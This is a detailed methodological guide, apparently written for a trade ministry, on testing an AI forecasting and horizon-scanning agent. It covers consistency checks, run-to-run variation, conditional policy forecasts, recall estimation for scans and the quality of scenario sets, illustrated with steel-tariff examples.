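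Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the violation is 0.01 or more, so this pair just fails. They chose that threshold to match the violation from forecasts of 50% and 60% for two outcomes of which exactly one must happen. A ministry could reasonably choose a different threshold. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but their violation is 0.057, about five times as large. This strictness is useful for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% could change a decision.

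### What consistency says about accuracy

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy in forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, without web search. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the overall arbitrage measure and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Checks on conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two question sets for the conditional check in the table above, and 0.78 and 0.75 for a longer version that links three events. The negation check was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

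Consistency and Brier scores are correlated partly because more capable models tend to do better on both. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the overall consistency measure. The team excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on overlapping questions about a stock's return the next day. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91). Their arbitrage measure, unlike the one above, is the smallest adjustment that would make a set of forecasts consistent, measured by the largest change to any single forecast. The average ranged from 0.2 percentage points for the best model to 20 for the worst,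 while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. These results cover only stock returns, so they are weak evidence about tariff forecasts.

The agent that Yuan and colleagues tested is closer to what the ministry would buy. It used GPT-5.1 with web search to answer recent ForecastBench questions. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 100% by 22 percentage points, and the sum for a full set of outcomes differed by 47 points. Both figures are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses, so the typical miss was smaller. The agent had trouble with the simplest check even though it was built on a recent model and had a respectable Brier score of 0.152.

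A forecaster can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. One who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. So does one who is certain of a false outcome and bases every other answer on it. Developers can also tune an agent to pass. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the arbitrage. This made it more consistent on the checks it was tuned for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy.

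Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs:

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations on nested questions |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reconciles the answers, without training for the task | 4.0% worse | −100% |
| Smallest mathematical adjustment that makes the answers consistent | 2.8% better | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | 6.6% better | −53% |
| A model trained to reconcile answers using the agent's reasoning | 9.3% better | −83% |
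| Platt scaling | 1.7% worse | +5% |

The untrained model's forecasts were fully consistent but less accurate than before. Platt scaling, the recalibration method described earlier, made the forecasts less consistent, so the ministry should check the consistency of the final figures that officials will see.

Training can also improve results on one check while worsening them on another. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast more accurately reduced arbitrage by 15% overall but worsened its results on negation. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training a model directly against an arbitrage measure removed the inconsistency and made the model more accurate at recalling facts, which is a different task from forecasting. A supplier could train an agent this way, so the ministry should write its own related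 questions and keep them private.

A failed check is more informative than a pass because it shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. If the agent gives 18% for a rise by June and 14% for a rise by December, changing both to 16% could spoil a correct forecast. A reviewer should compare the evidence behind the two answers, since one run may have found a gazette notice that the other missed. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning from their trained model, the model's improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

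Reading the explanation for a single forecast is a weaker test. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used GPT-4o to score written explanations from forecasting tournaments. The correlation between these scores and accuracy was 0.19 for individual forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. A ministry could use such scores to compare forecasters over many questions, but not to approve a single forecast about steel.

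### Repeating the same question

Suppose the ministry runs the agent five times on the steel question, with the same instructions and forecast date, and gets 10%, 12%, 14%, 15% and 19%. The mean is 14% and the standard deviation is 3.4 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the tester should repeat this on 20 or more similar questions, average the squared standard deviations and take the square root of that average.

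In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran their agent five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The standard deviation across the five runs averaged about 4 percentage points, and it was 10 or more for two or three questions. Their agent starts from a statistical model and records each later adjustment, so an agent that reasons only in prose may vary more.

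The spread determines how large a change in the forecast must be before it means anything. If s is the standard deviation of single runs and the ministry averages m runs on each occasion, chance alone will produce a larger change only 5% of the time than:

1.96 × s × √(2/m)

When s is 4 points, the limit is 11 points for single runs, 5 for averages of five runs and 3.5 for averages of ten. If the steel forecast rises from 14% in October to 22% in November, that 8-point change could easily be noise if each figure comes from one run, but probably isn't if each is an average of five.

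The same calculation helps when a forecast is close to a decision threshold. The ministry would start preparing exporters at 20%. If five runs average 18%, the margin of error is 3.5 points, so the agent's long-run average could be on either side of the threshold. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 16 runs. More runs give a more precise estimate of the agent's average answer, but they cannot correct an error that every run shares. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, 95% of one model's answers were identical across five runs, but its answers to related questions still conflicted.

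Noise can also cause a consistency check to fail. If the answers about an event and its negation each have a standard deviation of 4 points, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.7 points and will miss 100% by ten points or more about 8% of the time, even if the agent is consistent on average. The tester should therefore average several runs before applying the check. Noise was not the only cause of the violations in Yuan and colleagues' test. If it had been, averaging ten runs would have removed at least two-thirds of them, but it removed about half on nested questions and 42% on questions whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

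Some studies report reliability instead of a spread. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) defines it as the variance between cases divided by the total variance, and calculates it separately for repeated runs, changes of wording and changes of model. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made 6,075 forecasts three times each and found that about 96% of the variance lay between cases. At 96% reliability, an agent whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions still has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs on the same question.

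Yes/no conclusions can be less stable. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same data three times to decide whether stock returns were predictable. The three stronger models reached the same conclusion every time in 70% to 85% of samples. If the agent's brief ends with "prepare" or "do not prepare", the ministry should test that recommendation as well as the probability.

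Repeat runs should also include the kind of irrelevant details that officials put in real requests. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes to their questions, such as one saying that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, and most of the notes made the forecasts less consistent. The worst note increased inconsistency about tenfold. Changes in the news can also make forecasts vary between runs. The tester can exclude this effect by repeating the runs on a saved set of pages, then compare their spread with that of runs that search the live web.

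### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Officials often ask conditional questions, such as "If our government imposes a tariff on imported steel, will domestic steel prices rise by more than 10% within a year?" They also need a forecast for the case without the tariff, but only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) separates whether a forecast is correct for conditions that can occur from whether it is correct for those that remain counterfactual.

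Scoring only the forecasts whose condition occurred can misrepresent an agent's accuracy across all its conditional forecasts, because governments do not choose policies at random. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in lending, where tests on approved applicants misrepresent a model's accuracy for all applicants.

A larger problem is that the probability of a price rise given that the government adopts a tariff is different from the effect of adopting it. Suppose there are 100 comparable cases, and that governments mostly impose steel tariffs when cheap imports are flooding the market:

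| Cases in which prices rose | Tariff | No tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Import glut | 12 of 40 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| No glut | 7 of 10 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All cases | 19 of 50 (38%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

An agent that forecast a 38% chance of a price rise with a tariff and 42% without one would be perfectly calibrated. It would also be consistent, because the two figures average to the overall rate of 40%. But its forecasts could mislead an official into thinking that the tariff slightly reduces the risk. The tariff raises the risk by 20 points, with or without a glut. If governments imposed it in all 100 cases, prices would rise in 50, compared with 30 if they never did. The forecast is lower with a tariff because tariffs are more common during gluts, which hold prices down.

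The ministry knows whether there is a glut, so it should state that in the question. Other information that only decision-makers have would still affect the forecast. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on whether there will be a nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order would reveal something about the president's mood and therefore about what else he might do, so the price would reflect more than the effect of the no-fly zone. The economist Robin Hanson, who has also warned about hidden information, replied that markets will settle on the estimate that wins bets, and that this is the estimate to use for decisions. For the ministry, Dynomight's objection is stronger, because officials already know their own reasons for acting and need to know what the tariff would add.

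Randomised decisions give the best check on a forecast of an effect. A government can't randomise a national tariff, but it could randomise the order in which it changes duties on a list of minor products. The agent would forecast in advance the difference in outcomes between products whose duties change earlier and those whose duties change later. With 50 products in each group and true outcome rates of 50% and 30%, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the trial could detect only large forecast errors. Buyers might also switch from products with a higher duty to those without, which would make the comparison less reliable.

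Randomising only occasionally is less disruptive, but results accumulate slowly. If the ministry made 5% of 200 minor decisions by lottery, it would have only ten results. Randomisation can also encourage honest forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters may gain by misstating their beliefs when the option with the best forecast always wins, and that giving every option some chance of being chosen can prevent this.

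In a natural experiment, something other than officials' judgement decides who faces a policy. For instance, a duty might apply automatically once imports of a product pass a fixed volume. Products just above and just below that volume should be similar, so comparing their prices gives an estimate of the duty's effect. The tester can then compare this estimate with the agent's forecast. The estimate may not hold for products far from the cut-off. Well-known natural experiments are also poor tests because the agent may have read the published results.

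An expert panel can examine any policy, even one that no government has tried. Each specialist should estimate prices with and without the tariff before seeing the agent's answer, and list anything that could influence both the tariff decision and prices. This can expose a common cause that the agent missed, such as the glut, but it can't show that the agent's number is right, because the specialists may share the agent's assumptions.

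### Horizons of several years

If the ministry asks whether the partner will raise steel tariffs by the end of 2031, it can't wait for the outcome to check the forecast, but it can test whether the agent's forecasts are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such consistency checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028. Agents may be less consistent over long horizons. When Andrews and Sarkar asked one model about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, its average inconsistency was 0.7 to 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for the next day. The wording of the questions also differed, so the horizon may not be the only cause.

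Intermediate indicator questions provide some outcomes sooner. Suppose the agent gives a 25% chance that the partner opens a new steel investigation by the end of 2027. It puts the chance of higher tariffs by 2031 at 60% if that happens and 20% if it does not. Its overall forecast should then be:

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30

If the agent instead gives 45% when asked directly, its answers conflict. Paleka and colleagues include this check among their ten, but its results on their arbitrage measure had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.20 and −0.11). Here, the check mainly serves to commit the agent in advance to an interpretation of the evidence. If the investigation opens and the agent's forecast for 2031 rises only to 35%, a reviewer should find out whether other news explains the difference or whether the original 60% had no basis.

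The ministry can score the 25% forecast at the end of 2027, along with the agent's forecasts for other indicators such as plant closures or election results. Good scores would show that the agent forecasts these indicators well, but not that it is right about how likely an investigation is to lead to a tariff four years later. To check this, the ministry needs data on past cases, such as the share of earlier investigations that led to higher tariffs within four years.

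There is little evidence that people can forecast reliably this far ahead. Superforecasters have shown their advantage mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about risks 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, so expertise can help over decades, but only on some subjects. No comparable record exists yet for AI agents. For a 2031 forecast, the ministry should favour plans that work across a wide range of probabilities and update them as indicators resolve.

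## Checking a horizon scan for missed and false signals

The ministry also wants the agent to scan news and official publications every quarter for early signs that trading partners may restrict steel imports. Such a scan can go wrong in five ways:

- It misses a signal, such as a foreign steel association's request for an investigation.
- It includes something false or trivial, such as a minister's routine remark about fair trade.
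- It reports a real signal too late for the ministry to act.
- It lists one development twice because two outlets described it differently.
- It cites a source that doesn't support the claim.

Two measures summarise most of these errors:

Recall = relevant signals found / all relevant signals that exist

Precision = relevant signals found / all items listed

Suppose the agent lists 80 items. Reviewers strike out 8 duplicates and 12 items that are false, trivial or unsupported by their source. That leaves 60 relevant signals, so precision is 60/80, or 75%. To measure lateness, the tester records when the agent first listed each signal and sets a date after which that signal counts as missed. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of signals. A tester can estimate it by replaying a past period, running a human scan in parallel or planting known signals in the sources.

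### Replaying a past period

In a replay, the tester gives the agent only documents archived by, for example, the end of 2024, and checks whether its list includes early signs of what happened in 2025. The precautions against leakage described earlier also apply.

The greatest source of bias is choosing the surprises in hindsight. People remember the developments that became important and forget similar ones that faded. The remembered ones tend to have had more early coverage, which makes the agent's recall look higher than it is. Hindsight can also make the agent look worse than it is, because a reviewer who knows what happened may see a clear warning in a document that meant little at the time.

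In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a rule to choose past signals. For 25 established topics in AI research, they searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for research directions that were rare at first and then grew. A direction qualified only if its frequency in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. Two of the researchers reviewed the 125 candidates that passed the tests, and 66 remained.

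This rule is reproducible, but it relies on hindsight. It excludes directions that looked just as promising in 2023 and then stalled, so a system that listed one would be marked wrong. The researchers also told each system which topic had matured, a hint it would not have in a real scan.

The ministry could start from records kept for another purpose, such as ten partners' official gazettes, and list every steel duty announced in them in 2025. It should add cases where an industry asked for protection and nothing followed. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes would then read the 2024 documents for each case and decide whether they contained a signal worth reporting. Health agencies have suitable records for this kind of check. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) examined Spain's scans from 2016 to 2023 alongside full assessments of health technologies.

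### Running a human scan in parallel

For a parallel scan, the ministry asks a few analysts to cover the same subject and period without seeing the agent's list. Suppose they find 40 relevant signals, of which the agent also found 24. If the analysts' signals are a fair sample of all signals, the agent's recall is 24/40, or 60%. The same figures give an estimate of how many signals exist:

Estimated total = agent's signals × people's signals / signals both found = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

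This is capture-recapture estimation, which ecologists use to count animals they cannot all see at once. The two lists contain 76 different signals, so about 24 are missing from both. With a sample of only 40 signals, the 95% interval for the agent's recall is 45% to 74%.

The formula assumes that the two scans are independent, meaning that the agent is no more likely to find a signal because people found it. In practice, both will tend to find prominent developments and miss obscure ones. The figures above could have come from this situation:

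| | Signals that exist | Agent finds | People find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 40 | 30 | 28 | 21 |
| Obscure | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| All | 160 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The formula still gives a total of 100 and a recall of 60%, but 160 signals exist and the agent's recall is 37.5%. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right totals, so the tester should split the signals by prominence where possible. The estimate for obscure signals would be very uncertain, though, because finding two shared signals instead of three would raise it from 120 to 180.

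Data on disease surveillance show the same bias. In *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*, Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013) compared seven systems that search the web for health threats. Their reference list was 29 officially reported human cases and animal outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu from March 2010. Pairs of systems had about 10 events in common on average. Applying the capture-recapture formula to the averages gives a total of about 23 events and an average recall of 67%, but the true figures were 29 and 53%. The systems tended to find the same events. Seven of the 29 were found by at least six systems and eight by one or none, compared with about two and one if the systems had been independent.

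The agent's recall can also look too low if the analysts deliberately read sources that the agent doesn't use, because the two scans then overlap less. The analysts should search as they normally would, but without the agent's search tool, because otherwise both scans would miss anything that tool doesn't cover.

It takes less work to compare the scan with another organisation's published list. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared technologies that Singapore's health agency had prioritised and assessed, from a scan that identified 1,703, with Canada's top ten health technology trends. A top-ten list can show an embarrassing gap, but it is a poor basis for estimating recall, because each item changes the estimate by ten percentage points and the topics are probably already prominent.

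### Planting known signals

The tester can also plant known signals in a private copy of the agent's source stream. These are realistic developments that a good scan should report, unlike the false claims used to test whether an agent is easily misled. If the tester plants 30 signals and the agent reports 18, its recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%. The planted documents must stay out of the live scan because an official might act on them.

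Signals planted in test documents are often too easy to spot. A real early sign may be one sentence in the annex to a budget, while someone writing a test document tends to explain why the development matters. Adapting real, obscure documents reduces this problem. But an agent that looks for a second source may sensibly reject an invented event that appears nowhere else. The test also measures only whether the agent recognises signals in documents it receives, not whether it would have found those documents on its own.

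### Whether reviewers agree on what counts

All these tests depend on people deciding what counts as a signal. Two raters should judge the items separately, without knowing which came from the agent. Suppose they review 96 distinct items from the ministry's two lists. They both accept 70, both reject 14 and disagree on 12, with each rater accepting six that the other rejects. They agree on 87.5% of items, but each accepts 79% of them, so they would agree on 67% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

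κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.875 − 0.670) / (1 − 0.670) = 0.62

Zhou and colleagues' two reviewers, who had publication data to consult, reached a kappa of 0.75 on the 125 candidate signals, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Judgements of plausibility are less certain. When two annotators reviewed 100 predictions that matched nothing on the reference list, one judged 57% to be plausible signals and the other 49%. Some of the "false" signals in that test may therefore have been real signals missing from the reference list.

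Raters also have to decide when two items describe the same signal, and this can affect the estimate more than the formula does. If a loose rule raises the overlap between the ministry's two lists from 24 to 30, the agent's estimated recall rises from 60% to 75%. If a strict rule cuts the overlap to 20, estimated recall falls to 50%. The ministry should write the rule before anyone sees the lists. For instance, two items might match only if they concern the same country, product and proposed measure.

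### Languages, regions and weak signals

Average recall can hide regions that the agent barely covers. Suppose 25 of the analysts' 40 signals came from English-language sources and the agent found 19 of them (76%), but it found only 5 of the 15 from sources in other languages (33%). The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from 15% to 58%, but it is low enough to justify inspecting the log of pages the agent opened. If the agent opened no pages from a country, its failure to report signals from there is not evidence that there were none. The human team needs people who read the relevant languages, or both scans will have the same gap.

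*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) found large differences in outbreak detection between 24 countries. HealthMap, a system that collects disease reports from the web, detected all seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States but only 55% of those in India. It collected few reports from 12 countries, and it did not search for news in the official language of any of them. But language was not the only difference between countries, as HealthMap also detected a larger share of outbreaks in those with higher levels of human development.

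A scan can also favour topics that many outlets already cover. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, describe a tool from the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British centre that scans for new health technologies. It ranks news articles by the page of Google results on which they appeared, then by how many of the analyst's searches returned them. This is a reasonable way to find relevant articles, but it could push a lone report in a small outlet far down the list.

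The second tool ranks documents by their similarity to ones that an analyst has already marked as relevant. In a test on 1,262 news articles about quantum technology, an analyst who read the first half of the ranked list would have found 53% of the relevant articles, hardly better than reading in random order. Adding a language model's judgements raised this to 88%. It rose further to 96% when the researchers stopped counting vague, distant or indirectly relevant developments as relevant, but those are the developments that a search for weak signals is meant to catch.

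The ministry can test for this bias by planting the same 20 signals in two separate runs. Each signal appears in one local article in the first run and in ten articles from different outlets in the second. If the agent lists 6 signals in the first run and 16 in the second, it depends heavily on the amount of coverage. Some preference for repeated reports is sensible, because they may be independent confirmations, but an agent that lists a signal only after ten articles have covered it will rarely give early warning.

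### Measured performance

| Study | What was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barboza and colleagues | Web-based outbreak systems, 29 bird flu events | Recall 38% to 72% for seven systems; precision 3% to 24% for six |
| Ganser and colleagues | Two outbreak systems, 238 influenza outbreaks, 2013–2019 | Recall 74%, but 9% within two weeks of the outbreak's start |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Ranking of documents from 12 past health scans, with a language model | On average, 86% of relevant documents in the first half of the list |
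| Zhou and colleagues | Seven language-model systems, 66 early signals in AI research | Ten best guesses covered 8% to 19% of the signals |

Recall in the bird flu study depended on how the researchers looked for events. It ranged from 38% to 72% when they searched each system for events they already knew about. When they instead reviewed the signals that six of the systems had collected during March 2010, those systems had detected 31% to 38% of events before the official announcement. This second range is lower partly because the test excluded earlier detections, but it is still closer to what an analyst would experience.

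Combining the six systems raised detection to 72%, but only 21 of the 788 items collected (3%) were timely first reports. Many of the rest were duplicates or late reports rather than false alarms. A ministry that combines several scanning agents can expect the same trade-off unless it removes duplicates well.

The two systems Ganser and colleagues studied detected most outbreaks eventually but very few near the start, so their measured performance depends heavily on whether late detections count. The researchers inferred detection from changes in the number of reports, so an analyst reading the reports might have noticed some outbreaks sooner. Seasonal influenza is a familiar event, so neither study of outbreak systems shows how well an agent would recognise something new.

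For the health scans, Schmidt and colleagues report about 65% less reading at 95% recall. They set the 95% target in advance but calculated the saving afterwards, when they knew which documents were relevant. With a stopping rule that analysts could use during a scan, the average saving was about 20%. A single reviewer had judged relevance in each scan. The test covers only the ranking of documents that a search had already found, so a development missing from the search results would not lower the measured recall.

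In the most direct test of language models, by Zhou and colleagues, the best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of only 10.1%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The score makes the systems look worse than they are, because the researchers asked for at least ten predictions per list, while the reference lists averaged about two signals. A system that made ten different predictions and found both signals would have a precision of 20% and an F1 of only 33%. The coverage figures don't have this problem, but they are also low. One research agent covered 6.6% of signals without search and 18.2% with up to eight rounds of search, but only 10.4% with no limit. Leakage from training data may also have inflated the scores of the models without search. Newer models may do better, and the test used AI research papers, which are very different from trade gazettes.

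Other work on AI in foresight reports opinions or product features, which the ministry can't use to find out what an agent misses. The World Economic Forum's survey of practitioners, described earlier, is one example. In *Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design*, experts gave their impressions of a prototype in three cases, on electoral, environmental and labour law. In *OP56 Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning*, O'Keefe and Marshall (2025) used chatbots to compare 25 models on 32 features, such as whether an organisation could run the model on its own computers.

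Suppliers' figures are also hard to compare. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) notes that the field has no standard guidance for reporting how a scan identified, selected and prioritised technologies. If a supplier claims 90% recall, the ministry should ask who compiled the reference list, which languages it covered, how the raters matched signals and how late a signal could arrive and still count.

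## Checking scenarios and the assumptions behind them

The ministry also asks its agent for scenarios of how a steel dispute could unfold and for a brief that recommends what to do. No outcome can show whether a scenario was right, so a reviewer has to check how coherent the scenarios are and whether the recommendation depends on the assumptions the brief gives for it.

### What to judge a scenario set on

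Scenario planners broadly agree on what makes a good set of scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) turns five criteria (plausibility, internal consistency, relevance, challenge and differentiation) into rules that planning software can enforce. The software is not a language model, but a person can apply the same rules to an agent's scenarios. The table splits plausibility into causal steps and incentives.

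| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | A steel scenario that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Can everything in the story be true together? | The partner bans steel imports, and our sales there grow |
| Causal steps | Does each event follow from an earlier one or lead to a later one? | The partner's government falls, and nothing depends on it |
| Incentives | Does each actor serve its own aims? | The partner's steelmakers oppose a duty that would help them, for no stated reason |
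| Relevance | Does the story affect the decision? | The partner changes its safety rules for steel mills, and exports stay the same |
| Challenge | Does it question what the ministry expects? | The partner is bluffing, as the ministry already believes |
| Spread | Do the scenarios differ on the main uncertainties? | The duty rises in March, in May or in July |

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the consistency rule with a simplified version of the oil company Shell's 1972 scenario exercise. In it, an embargo requires a united cartel, so the program rejects a story in which the cartel splits while its embargo continues.

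The program's rules for relevance and challenge are too strict for the ministry. They require every scenario to end with a change in something the organisation cares about and an outcome it does not expect. Together, they could exclude the scenario in which the duty stays at 10%. The ministry needs that scenario because it shows the cost of preparing for an increase that does not happen.

Consistency is hard to judge by eye when a scenario has many parts. Cross-impact balance is a formal method for checking it. Experts rate how strongly each development promotes or hinders each of the others, commonly from −3 to +3. The analyst then adds up the ratings, and every development in the scenario must have a higher total than its alternatives. Suppose a scenario combines profitable steelmakers, a protectionist government and a higher duty:

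- Higher duty: −2 (steelmakers are profitable) + 3 (government is protectionist) = +1
- Same duty: +2 − 3 = −1

The higher duty passes the check. If the government favours open trade instead, with ratings of −2 for a higher duty and +2 for keeping the duty the same, the totals become −4 and +4, and the scenario fails. The analyst repeats the check for the steelmakers and the government.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes using one language model to simulate the whole expert panel, which saves time and leaves a record of every rating. But if the same model produces both the ratings and the stories, checking the stories against the ratings shows only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other.

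A reviewer can also compare old scenario sets with what happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues started their program from conditions on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. In its scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs among six countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, all between pairs that the scenarios had put at war. A similar set for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers chose the countries and canals after the events, which weakens this evidence. The ministry can avoid that problem by storing each scenario set now and, two years later, listing the important developments that none of the scenarios included.

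### Why detail persuades

Language models write fluent detail, which makes a story easier to believe and less likely to come true. Suppose the agent's main scenario has five steps. The partner's largest steelmaker reports heavy losses, the industry asks for an investigation, the investigation finds harm, the government raises the duty, and our exporters lose a third of their sales there. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is:

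0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones happen, has about a 33% chance of coming true. A sixth step at 80% would lower the chance to 26%, while probably making the story more vivid. People can overestimate the chance of such a story even when they judge each step correctly. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, attributes this to the "simulation heuristic", the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine.

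The chance that the duty rises is higher than the 33% chance of the whole scenario. The first four steps, which end with the duty rising, have a 41% chance, and the government could also raise the duty without an investigation. If such other routes add 10 percentage points, the duty has a 51% chance of rising. The ministry should therefore ask for the probability of the outcome separately from the probability of any one scenario that includes it.

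### How people rate generated scenarios

Most studies of generated scenarios ask people whether the scenarios seem plausible. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write short stories about harms from AI in the news media in 2029, then rewrite each one as if the European Union's transparency rules for AI were in force. A group of 234 people in the United States rated 117 pairs of stories. They gave the original stories 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity. They rated the rewritten versions 0.38 lower for severity but only 0.03 lower for plausibility.

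The fall in severity does not show that the rules would work. The researchers told GPT-4 to rewrite each story in light of the law, which may have led the model to show the law succeeding. In one original story, a fabricated scandal drives a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and all news consumers pay attention to the fact-checkers, which is a very optimistic assumption. On average, raters found the rewritten stories about as plausible as the originals, so a high plausibility rating is poor evidence that somebody has checked a story's assumptions.

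Replacing human raters with a model changes the ratings. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a language model rated all 8,356 generated scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work, and workers rated 450 of them in their own fields.

| Rating out of 5 | Workers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the job task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
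| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |

The model gave higher ratings than the workers for plausibility, where a reviewer most needs to be strict. It gave lower ratings for originality, perhaps because its training data covered many risks that were new to the workers. These gaps are only approximate because the two groups rated different numbers of scenarios.

In *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), two of the researchers judged 30 of 34 generated scenarios valid, meaning that the text depicted the impact they had requested. One climate expert and two small language models then scored whether the text stuck to its source material and answered the request. A scenario could score well on these checks even if no government would behave as it describes.

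### Whether models write narrow sets

Barnett and colleagues first gave GPT-4 only broad themes and had it write ten stories on each. Under "well-being", nine of the ten stories dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. The researchers then prompted the model with each of 50 specific harms, and it produced adequate stories for 39 of them. The wider range of harms came from the researchers' list, which two of them had helped compile from human-written stories in earlier work.

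Models newer than GPT-4 may also converge on a few ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that, on open-ended requests, individual models repeat themselves and different models give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found similar convergence in most of the languages, so asking in another language does not reliably prevent it.

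Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but the rest contained many different ideas rather than a second cluster. Much of that variety came from answers that offered several metaphors at once. The researchers also showed that the original similarity threshold was too low, because 20% to 32% of paired answers with different ideas counted as near-identical. But answers to the same request exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Nobody had measured how varied people's answers would be. Simple changes to the instructions increased the models' variety.

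None of these tests used policy scenarios. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), a position paper, cites work in which AI-assisted scenario building showed promise for producing diverse sets, but does not measure diversity itself. The ministry should therefore measure its own agent. Suppose it picks three uncertainties with two outcomes each: whether the duty rises, whether other countries follow, and whether our government retaliates. This gives eight possible combinations. The agent writes ten scenarios, of which seven share one combination, two share another, and one has a third. Schaeffer and colleagues use a statistic that suits this case, the effective number of ideas, where p_i is the share of scenarios with combination i:

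Effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i) = exp(0.80) = 2.2

The ten scenarios contain only about as much variety as two equally common ones would. Running the agent more times would add variety slowly, because an idea that appears in 3% of runs has only a 26% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. It is better to assign each run a different combination of outcomes for the three uncertainties, as Barnett and colleagues did with their list of harms. The reviewer should also ask people what the three uncertainties leave out, since no run will cover a possibility they exclude.

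### Auditing the assumptions in a brief

Suppose the agent's brief recommends that the ministry start a scheme in January to help steel exporters find buyers in other countries. An audit tests in four steps whether this recommendation follows from the brief's assumptions.

The reviewer lists the stated assumptions, then asks what else must be true for each step in the argument to follow. The unstated assumptions found this way are usually more useful, because the writer has not defended them.

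To rank the assumptions, two people score each one from 1 to 5 for both importance (how much the recommendation would change without it) and weakness of support. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough order for checking the assumptions, highest first.

| Assumption | Stated? | Importance | Weakness of support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The duty would apply to our exports, with no exemption | No | 5 | 4 | 20 |
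| Other countries stay open to our steel | No | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| The partner decides before its autumn election | Yes | 3 | 3 | 9 |
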